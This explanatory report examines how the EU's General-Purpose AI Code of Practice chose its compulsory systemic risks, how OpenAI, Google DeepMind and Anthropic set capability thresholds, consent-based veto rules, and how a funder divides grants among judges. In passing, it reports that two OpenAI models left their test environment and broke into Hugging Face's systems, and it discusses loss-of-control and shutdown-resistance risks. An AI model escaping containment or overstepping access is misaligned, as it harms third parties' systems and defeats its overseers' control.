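The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, organized the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Participants from companies, universities and civil society joined four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance.

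Chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The AI Office selected them for expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and tried to balance gender and geography. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned of its extreme risks, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

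*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counts 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. But the participants did not all have the same access to the chairs. AI companies had workshops with them before the second draft came out. When the European Commission (2025) published the third draft, it said the chairs also planned to invite civil society groups to additional workshops, but by then discrimination was already off the compulsory list.

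The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked people to rate each measure in the draft on a scale from "removed" to "close to where it needs to be". It stated that the final Code should reflect the submissions "as far as possible". Such ratings can show which passages people dislike, but they are weak evidence of people's priorities. Someone who wanted discrimination removed from the list of risks and someone who wanted it covered much more broadly might both give the passage a low rating. The AI Office would have had to ask respondents directly how much they cared about discrimination compared with cyberattacks.

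### Four versions of the list

The drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). The Act had set a deadline of 2 May. The table tracks seven harms across the four versions.

| Harm | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
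| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control over AI | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | No longer separate | No longer separate | No longer separate |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory, with exceptions | Optional | Left to the company |
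| Privacy violations | Optional | Companies must consider it | Optional | Left to the company |

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) named six compulsory risks and let companies add others. They also asked readers what criteria should make a risk systemic, which risks to add first, and how to deal with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and intimate images made without the subject's consent.

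The chairs published the list a month before its criteria, which appeared in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The draft presents the criteria as the considerations the chairs had used. That may be true, but readers could not check whether the chairs had instead chosen criteria to fit risks they had already picked. A regulator can avoid this suspicion by settling the criteria first.

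The second draft moved automated AI research into a broader entry on loss of human oversight. It kept discrimination on the list, with exceptions for lawful free expression and intentional misuse. It also treated other harms more strictly, since companies now had to consider a further list that included privacy, surveillance, sexual abuse images, economic stability and the environment.

The third draft reversed that. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*, it put discrimination on an optional list with privacy, freedom of expression, sexual abuse images, democratic processes and the environment. Only the four risks later kept in the final text remained compulsory.

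### The reasons the chairs gave

The second draft's criteria fall into three groups. Some repeat the Act's definition. Others concern whether the harm could happen quickly, set off further harms, be impossible to reverse, or follow from the actions of only a few people. The rest are practical: whether the risk is recognized in major international reports, whether a model's developer can assess it, and whether anyone has shown how to do so.

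Discrimination does well on the practical criteria. Researchers have been testing AI for bias for years, and one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, names harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. It does less well on speed and irreversibility. Loss of control is nearly the opposite. It could be impossible to reverse, but Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a response to the third draft from a company that hosts open AI models, argued that no established science existed for assessing it. Which of the two has the better claim to a place on the list therefore depends on the weight given to each criterion, which the second draft doesn't specify.

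The chairs may not have weighed the criteria against each other, because the Act's first condition alone could have decided the outcome. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), attributes the change to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk is systemic only if high-impact capabilities cause it. The second draft had described discrimination as a result of "model propensities", or tendencies, rather than capabilities. That description fits the narrow reading poorly and probably made discrimination easier to remove.

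A statement that the chairs of the safety chapter issued with the final text supports this explanation. In the version on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say the "core component" of the Act's definition is that the risk must be specific to capabilities at the frontier. They asked the Commission to announce that it would apply the obligations only to such risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chairs were also concerned because they expected hundreds of models to pass that threshold within a few years, and they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

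The statement says the work required "difficult trade-offs" but not what the chairs gave up or what they got in return. It does not mention discrimination or any other harm that was removed from the compulsory list. By contrast, Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management published its weights, so an environmental group could work out how far its own weights differed from the committee's.

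The drafts include a principle that commitments should be stricter where a risk is in a higher tier, or where it is uncertain but could cause severe harm. This is a value judgement that favours preventing rare disasters over common injuries, and many people would agree with it. But the principle sets no threshold for how severe an uncertain harm must be to take priority over a frequent one.

### Objections from both sides

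Rights groups had asked for an explicit weighing of risks from the start. In its response to the first draft, CDT (2024) complained that the drafters were "implicitly calculating" the probability and severity of harms, and asked them to do so openly and with evidence. CDT thought this would justify a broader entry on discrimination, since current models showed serious bias and many organizations would use them to make decisions about people.

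The request was fair, but it might not have produced the answer CDT wanted. An open calculation requires a probability for an AI-assisted biological attack, which nobody can estimate well, and a way to compare deaths with lost job offers. The experts in the later Delphi study had trouble with both. A rough published estimate would still have given CDT something to dispute.

Objections grew sharper after the third draft. A joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), protested that the draft now left rights violations, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures in an appendix. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT's European office told Euronews (2025) that the draft confirmed what many had feared. CAIDP, another advocacy group, had belonged to three of the working groups but still thought the text was moving away from the spirit of the Act.

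Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act also objected, including Brando Benifei, who had steered it through the European Parliament. They told the Commission that lawmakers had never meant to make the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary. In their view, the chairs had confused the question of which models the Act's strictest rules cover with the question of which risks companies must assess. A model's capabilities help to decide whether those rules apply to it, but once they do, the company must assess all the systemic risks the model poses, including those to fundamental rights.

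Neither side's reading fits the text perfectly. The definition of systemic risk includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", so the chairs did not invent the condition. But if that condition excludes discrimination, it is hard to see why the recital names discrimination as an example. A court could settle the question. Losing on a legal interpretation therefore differs from losing on weights, because the losing side can try to show that the interpretation is wrong.

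Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to a common standard instead of certifying each car separately. It was defending the Code as a whole, but the comparison also supports listing discrimination as a systemic risk. If a model is biased when judging job applicants, every hiring program built on it may inherit the bias, and the model's developer is well placed to find it.

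Hugging Face, by contrast, objected that loss of control was closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It also said that small open developers could not prove they had guarded against a risk that scientists had not agreed how to measure. A large company could at least produce related test results. The concern about small developers remains reasonable, but the claim that loss of control is implausible is now harder to defend. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's own systems (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

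*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), an academic study of the Code, describes a tension throughout the negotiations between people who wanted to focus on extreme risks to society and people who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. It calls the result a compromise. That is true of the whole chapter but less true of the compulsory list, which, as the study points out, covers fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation.

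### Four specified risks and a search for others

The final text calls the four compulsory risks "specified systemic risks":

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks cover helping people to carry out attacks or cause accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
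- Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Samwald and colleagues also require every company to look for other systemic risks:

1. The company lists risks that its model could pose under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to draw on a set of examples, which includes discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, democratic processes, concentration of power and sexual abuse images.
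2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The three conditions from the Act are essential. Other features, such as speed and irreversibility, also count towards treating a risk as systemic.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

A risk that passes then goes through the same later stages as the four specified risks. The company gathers evidence, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must not go ahead until it has made the risk acceptable.

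This gave rights groups more than the third draft had. Companies must consider whether discrimination is a systemic risk of their model, though they can decide that it is not. They must also describe to the AI Office how they looked for additional risks. The Code names discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, which the AI Office can cite if a company dismisses the risk of discrimination too quickly.

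The rules for the two groups of risks still differ at the next stage. For each specified risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This flexibility makes sense for a harm like discrimination, which depends less on a model's abilities than on how people use it, but it makes companies' standards harder to compare.

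### Priority whatever the size

Suppose a company is about to release a model that businesses will use to screen two million job applicants a year, and the model will wrongly reject 20,000 of them because it is biased. The company expects its tests to show that the model adds almost nothing to the risk of mass manipulation.

Under the Code, the company has to run those tests, define tiers for manipulation and justify its conclusion. For discrimination, it first asks whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. If older models show the same bias, it can answer no and stop there, even if the model would wrongly reject 200,000 people.

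The Code uses a threshold rule to decide which risks belong on the list, and the thresholds concern the kind of risk as well as its size. An additive score can't work this way. If discrimination has any weight above zero, and its score rises in proportion to the number of people harmed, then enough wrongful rejections will outweigh a small risk of manipulation. Oddly, under the narrow reading, the more widely older models already cause a harm, the weaker the case for calling it systemic.

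The list would also divide the hypothetical regulator's stakeholders. Catastrophic misuse, the main concern of security officials, is among the specified risks, while the main concerns of consumer advocates and labour representatives are among the examples that each company judges for itself. Those examples include concentration of power, one of the Delphi panel's leading risks.

One advantage of this structure is that companies cannot use their work on fairness to excuse neglecting biological weapons. Every signatory assesses the same four risks, so the AI Office can compare their reports and easily see whether one is missing. The list also avoids rank reversal, because adding a fifth risk would not change what companies must do about the other four. The chairs could also finish their work without getting hundreds of participants to agree on the worth of a life or a right.

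The list doesn't show the trade-offs behind it. A rights group can see that discrimination is off the list and infer the legal reason. But it can't tell whether the chairs thought the harm less likely, less serious or someone else's responsibility, so it doesn't know what evidence would change the result. A published weight, even a crude one, would have shown how much more harm discrimination would have to cause to be included.

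Nor does the Code avoid aggregation entirely. Besides judging each risk, a company must show that its model's "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. The Code doesn't say how to combine a moderate risk of cyberattacks with a low risk of losing control, and it allows estimates in words as well as numbers. Each company therefore has to do privately what the chairs did not do in public. (How companies set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks is the subject of the next section.)

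### Enforcement since August 2026

The Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. According to a participant's page, *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to sign in July 2025, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies, though signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

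The obligations have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For models already on the market when the rules began to apply, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

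The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The office has few people to read the answers. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), whereas the chairs had wanted an AI safety unit of 100. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission faced criticism over both the pace of enforcement and its resourcing. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

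A small staff makes the short compulsory list more useful, because officials can quickly check that a report covers four named risks. It also weakens the open category, because to challenge a company that left out discrimination, officials would have to examine its reasoning and argue over what "specific to high-impact capabilities" means.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets the July 2025 text's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It sets priorities for companies putting that commitment into practice but does not address the choice of risks. The chairs had recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, such as every two years, with input from stakeholders. On a two-year schedule, rights groups could next argue for a longer list in mid-2027.

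The Act itself has changed more, and the changes have both helped and hurt the groups that lost. Gao reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, bans from 2 December 2026 AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent. Campaigners who had failed to get these harms onto the compulsory list therefore won an outright ban. But the same law postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring software, until December 2027. At least until then, the delay weakens the argument that discrimination could be dropped from the Code because other parts of the Act would deal with it.

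There is little public evidence of how companies use the open category. One company's framework from August 2025 calls the four specified risks its "primary" categories and commits the company to identifying any others, but that doesn't show which harms the company has considered and rejected. The company is supposed to explain those decisions in its report to the AI Office, but outsiders may never see the report. Since August 2026 anyone has been able to complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, and people who work with AI companies have a confidential channel for reporting one. A rights group that suspects a company of dismissing discrimination too easily can complain, but it may have to do so without knowing the company's reasons.

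## Thresholds and vetoes at AI companies

The EU's Code names four risks that companies must always assess, but each company still decides how much risk would make it hold back a model. The leading developers explain these decisions in safety frameworks. Each framework lists a few severe risks and, for each one, sets a capability level at which the company must add safeguards or stop. The companies don't weight the risks against each other. A risk missing from the list didn't meet the test for inclusion, and someone who worries most about that risk can ask what the test was.

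### How three companies choose their risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit tests. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it passes all five:

- Plausible: OpenAI can trace a path by which advanced AI would cause the harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that show how close a model is to enabling it.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
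- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three risks met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has worked out what they should be. A group of company leaders recommends what to do, and OpenAI's top management decides.

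Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has no such checklist. Google uses its own expertise and outside research to judge which risks could be severe, then works out the main ways a model could cause each harm. The threshold, called a critical capability level, is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause the harm that way. Before releasing a model that reaches a threshold, Google must make a "safety case" and decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026, Google added lower thresholds for some harms that are significant but not severe.

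Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence. It leaves the criteria for choosing among these risks to the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises that, if it is clearly ahead of its rivals, it will delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety argument.

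The table shows which risks have thresholds in the three frameworks.

| Risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Yes | No |
| AI that evades human control | Under research | Yes | Yes |
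| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Yes, exploratory | No |

The companies agree on only two of the six. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called it odd that Anthropic still left cyberattacks out of its core list. He understood the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thought the company had to deal with them anyway. A policy proposal on Anthropic's website does include offensive cyber operations among the catastrophic risks that a law should prioritize.

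### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, saying that the risks did not meet its criteria and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would continue to ban the use of its products for political campaigning and to investigate influence operations. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported the new threshold.

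The companies disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Google acknowledges in its framework that manipulation causes harm more slowly than other risks and that society can defend itself. Under OpenAI's fifth test, such considerations count against tracking the risk at all, whereas Google uses them only to argue against very costly security for models that could be used for manipulation.

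OpenAI and Google also treat missing evidence differently. OpenAI wants a workable measurement before it tracks a risk, while Google listed manipulation as "exploratory" and kept working on the measurement. In an experiment that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers randomly assigned people to an AI explicitly told to steer them, an AI not told to, or no AI. They compared people's attitudes before and after and observed their behavior. Google's approach makes it harder to neglect a risk just because nobody has studied it yet, but a threshold that nobody can measure well won't stop many releases.

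OpenAI did not say which of the five tests persuasion failed. The severity test is the hardest for it to meet, because only deaths, grave injuries and economic losses count. If AI-generated propaganda swung a national election without causing deaths, grave injuries or major economic losses, the harm would not qualify, however badly it damaged democracy. No forecast could change that, so people who think such harm is severe have to challenge the definition.

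*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an internet forum, raised other problems with the April 2025 version. It expressed moderate worry about where OpenAI had set the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks, and pointed out that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's law and the EU's Code. The framework covers the same four risks as the Code, so it brings harmful manipulation back into OpenAI's documents, though not into the list OpenAI uses to decide releases. It defines three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, for which OpenAI says monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may be true of influence operations, which depend on what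 users do with a model. But the Code calls for measurable tiers for all four risks, so the AI Office could reasonably ask why manipulation has none.

The two OpenAI documents also set different severity thresholds. The newer one includes harms that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion in a single incident, which implies that one death is equivalent to about $20 million in damage. In the older one, the implied figure is closer to $100 million.

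### What a threshold does that a weighted score can't

Suppose a company scores each risk that remains after safeguards on a scale from 0 to 100 and won't release a model if any score is above 50.

| Model | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Average | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 10 | 45 | No |
| Q | 45 | 49 | 47 | Yes |
| R | 10 | 80 | 45 | No |

P is safer than Q by the average, because its low risk of cyberattacks offsets its high risk of helping someone build a weapon. The threshold rule doesn't let a low risk in one area offset a high risk in another, so people who fear weapons above all can accept the rule without first agreeing with everyone else on how much a cyberattack matters.

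As with the EU's list, rank reversal can't occur. If the company adds manipulation as a third risk, Q might fail on it, but a good score on manipulation can't make P pass.

The rule treats all scores below the limits the same. Q is one point from the limit on cyberattacks and five points from the limit on weapons, yet it passes, just as a model that scores zero on both would. The rule also doesn't show whether P or R is worse, which matters if the company has only enough engineers to fix one of them this year. OpenAI already has to set priorities within a single category. It tests for biological threats before chemical ones because the biological threats could be more severe, a judgement that doesn't come from the thresholds.

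Who sets the thresholds therefore matters, and the companies set their own. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons once. The July revision clarified that the research threshold is not met if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but the change still narrowed what meets the threshold. The chief executive and one other officer propose such changes for the board to approve.

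### Trade-offs after the line

Crossing a threshold often starts a discussion about trade-offs. Google's framework says that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic's risk reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

The companies also consider their competitors' releases. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it says so publicly and that it stays more protective than the other developer. Google may likewise conclude that its release adds little risk if similar models are already available with few protections. These clauses are sensible if the danger already exists, but they let a rival's release change the verdict on an unchanged model, which a pure threshold rule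 would prevent.

Applying these thresholds still takes judgement. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model with such capabilities could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of models with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead tightened security, extended its monitoring of Astra and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

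OpenAI could argue that it had not confirmed that Astra was Critical, or that the new controls were the safeguards the framework called for. The first argument is weak because OpenAI's own governance framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. The second is hard for outsiders to judge because the April 2025 framework did not specify what a Critical standard would require, a gap the forum critique had identified.

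Thresholds also depend on the quality of the tests behind them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said it was less confident in its assessment of one internal model than in earlier assessments. The company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' capabilities. Anthropic had no plans to release that internal model externally.

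### Asking people what they would accept

Company thresholds are based on what a model can do. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study thresholds based on how many people find an option acceptable. Each person says how much they value every option and which ones they consent to. A rule then determines which options have society's consent. All of the options may pass, or none, and someone else later chooses among those that pass.

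Dong and colleagues give three reasons to block an option:

- Too few people accept it.
- It comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority.
- A clearly better option is available, such as one that everybody accepts.

The simplest rule uses only the first reason and passes every option that at least a fixed share of people accept. Dong and colleagues prove that only rules of this kind judge each option independently of the others and also meet three conditions: the rule treats all people alike, it treats two options alike if everyone values them equally, and an option that passes still passes if one more person accepts it.

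It is fairly easy to see why. If the rule ignores all other options, the verdict on an option can depend only on who accepts it. Because the rule treats people alike, only their number matters. Treating equally valued options alike means that the same numbers must be enough for every option. And since extra acceptance never hurts, if six acceptances are enough, so are seven. That leaves a single cut-off. (It may be so high that nothing passes.)

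Under the proof's conditions, a company that wanted to put each release plan to stakeholders on its own merits would only have to decide what share of them must accept it. The proof doesn't show that companies are right to use capability thresholds, which don't depend on how many people accept a plan.

Requiring a fixed share of people to accept an option gives small groups no protection. If the share is half, a minority can never block an option, however badly that option would harm them.

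### A minority of three

To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt a rule from the economist Hervé Moulin that gives each group veto power in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share s/n of the people can block an option if no member accepts it and the options that every member prefers to it make up more than 1 − s/n of all options. In effect, 30% of the people can block roughly the 30% of options they like least, if they agree on which those are.

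Suppose a company asks seven app developers and three election officials about five ways to release a very persuasive model.

| Release plan | Developers' ranking | Officials' ranking | People who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Anyone can use it online | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Users must prove their identity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Approved companies only | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Outside safety researchers only | 5 | 1 | 3 |

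Under a 50% threshold, the first two plans pass, and the officials find both unacceptable.

Under the veto rule, the officials are 30% of the group, so they can block a plan if they all prefer more than 70% of the plans to it. They prefer four of the five plans (80%) to downloads, so they can block downloads, but they prefer only three (60%) to online use, so they can't block that. The developers are 70% of the group, so they can block a plan if they all prefer more than 30% of the plans to it. They prefer at least two of the five (40%) to each of the other three plans, so they can block all three. This leaves online use, which the officials dislike but fear less than downloads, the developers' favourite.

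The company can explain the result to both sides by naming the group that blocked each blocked plan. It can also tell the officials why they failed to block online use. If one of them had found downloads acceptable, downloads would have passed, because the other two could have blocked it only by preferring more than 80% of the five plans to it, and there are only four others.

Dong and colleagues also propose a stronger version, which compares a group's size with the number of people who accept the plan instead of the total number of people. The officials' power rises from 3/10 to 3/7, or 43%. They can now block any plan if they prefer more than 57% of the options to it, so online use fails too. No plan passes, so the company can't release the model in a way that protects everyone's interests by this standard. With eight developers instead of seven, the officials' power would be 3/8, or 37.5%,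 and online use would pass.

Unlike a simple threshold, a veto of this kind can be weakened by adding near-duplicate plans to the list. Suppose the company splits the download plan into four nearly identical versions, making eight plans in all. Under the original veto rule, the officials can block a version only if they prefer at least six of the eight plans to it, so they can block at most the two versions they like least, and the other two pass. A group with a veto therefore needs a say in what goes on the list, or at least a rule against near-duplicates.

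### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues applied several rules to existing data. The last column of the table counts the cases in which a 50% threshold passed at least one option that some group could have blocked under the proportional veto.

| Dataset | What people judged | Cases | Cases with a blockable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | Four AI answers to an ethical prompt | 319 | 50 |
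| Synthetic | Five options, with computer-generated voters | 600 | 115 |
| Political | Candidates in real elections | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney exchange | Who should have priority for a kidney | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | Policies for driverless cars in moral dilemmas | 60 | 0 |

The kidney data most closely resemble a dispute about weights. Each of 301 people had weighted eight features of patients, and the researchers counted a person as accepting a patient if the weighted total was positive. The majority threshold overrode a group with a valid veto in more than half of these cases, so the problem can be common when people weight the same features differently.

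The proportional veto had the opposite fault. In 52 of the CoVal cases and in every political, kidney and Moral Machine case, it passed options that most people rejected. In the median election survey, only 4% of people accepted the least popular candidate it passed. Most people can dislike an option without any group of them agreeing on enough better options to veto it.

The stronger veto avoided both faults in all five datasets. An option needs at least 50% acceptance to pass it, and small groups keep roughly proportional power. But it often passed options that some people rejected even when everyone accepted another option. Dong and colleagues therefore add a final step based on majority comparisons, which removes such options and keeps all the leading ones when the comparisons form a cycle. The combined rule satisfies all three principles but is very selective. In the kidney data, it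 usually left only one or two of the 100 patients.

These tests show how the rules treat opinions people had already given. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer honestly, but a group with a real veto would have a reason to call options unacceptable even when it doesn't believe they are. No company appears to have used the method to decide on a release.

### What companies have asked the public

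Companies have consulted the public about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. In 2025 OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people from different countries to judge its models' answers, then changed some of its written rules for model behaviour.

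Neither exercise asked people which severe risks the company should track or where it should set the thresholds, and there is no public sign that such input has ever determined either. OpenAI says it chooses which risks to track by drawing on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a few people still make many of the most important choices in AI development. They argue that public input should begin with whether to build a system for a particular use at all.

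Much of the work on thresholds, such as judging whether a model would help someone make a virus, is too technical for the public. But a panel of citizens could judge whether manipulating an election is a severe harm when nobody dies, and how many deaths a company should have to foresee before it delays a product.

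## How funders divide money between judges who disagree

A funder can divide its budget, whereas a company has to either release a model or hold it back. People who cannot agree on one list of priorities can therefore each direct part of the money without merging their weightings. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides money between individual judges. Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, divides it between broad moral outlooks.

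### How the S-process works

SFF runs grant rounds mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It calls the people who judge applications "recommenders" and its method the "S-process", short for simulation process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes how it works:

1. For every applicant, each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall.
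2. Software turns these estimates into a trial set of grants. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn some money goes to the applicant for whom that recommender thinks the next dollar would do most good.
3. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates. They pick topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many as they like.
4. The software recalculates the grants until the last meeting, when the estimates become final.
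5. The funders state how much they value deferring to each recommender, which affects how much money each one directs. They can also adjust the final grants.

Suppose three recommenders direct $1 million each, and two labs, E and M, have applied. One recommender is enthusiastic about lab E, while the other two think it is worthless. All three think fairly well of lab M. The table shows how much good each recommender thinks the next dollar to each lab would do.

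| Money the lab already has | Lab E, enthusiast | Lab E, other two | Lab E, average | Lab M, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| $1 million | 6 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| $2 million | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| $3 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If SFF averaged the estimates, lab M would get all $3 million, because the average value of its next dollar stays above 3 until the money runs out. Under the S-process, the enthusiast gives lab E $1 million, and the other two recommenders, who see no value in lab E, give lab M $2 million.

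The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the fund designed its system to generally favour applications that at least one recommender is excited to fund, so the grants don't represent the group's average opinion.

### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in SFF's 2025 round, with six in the Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with concentrated authority, and three in a Fairness Track concerned with people who lack power. SFF also created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated judge that used the average of all twelve people's estimates. The recommended grants totaled $34.3 million, well above the $10–20 million SFF had expected. About $29 million of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

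The table shows where the money for six AI safety and governance groups came from, in thousands of dollars.

| Grantee | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 | 2,035 |
| AI Policy Institute | 958 | 584 | 0 | 93 | 1,635 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
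| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | 0 | 0 | 195 | 0 | 195 |

A few supporters can account for most of an organization's funding. MIRI got 97% of its money from the three people in the Freedom Track and none from the simulated average. The average might still have funded MIRI if the Freedom Track hadn't, because the Freedom Track's money may have reduced what further dollars could achieve.

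GovAI shows the opposite pattern. It received nothing from the Main Track, but would have received more under the simulated average than any track gave it. This may be partly because most of GovAI's money was a matching pledge, which paid 25 cents for each dollar GovAI raised elsewhere. GovAI needed about $2.8 million from other donors to claim the full pledge, and the software gave applicants credit for the outside money their pledges would attract.

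The three recommenders in the Freedom Track directed $14 million, or 41% of the total, while the three in the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million, or 5%. SFF had expected each track to direct $2–4 million. Tallinn's choices about whom to defer to probably explain much of the gap. But applications flagged only for fairness received $3.6 million, compared with $1.1 million for those flagged only for freedom, because recommenders often funded applications from outside their own track.

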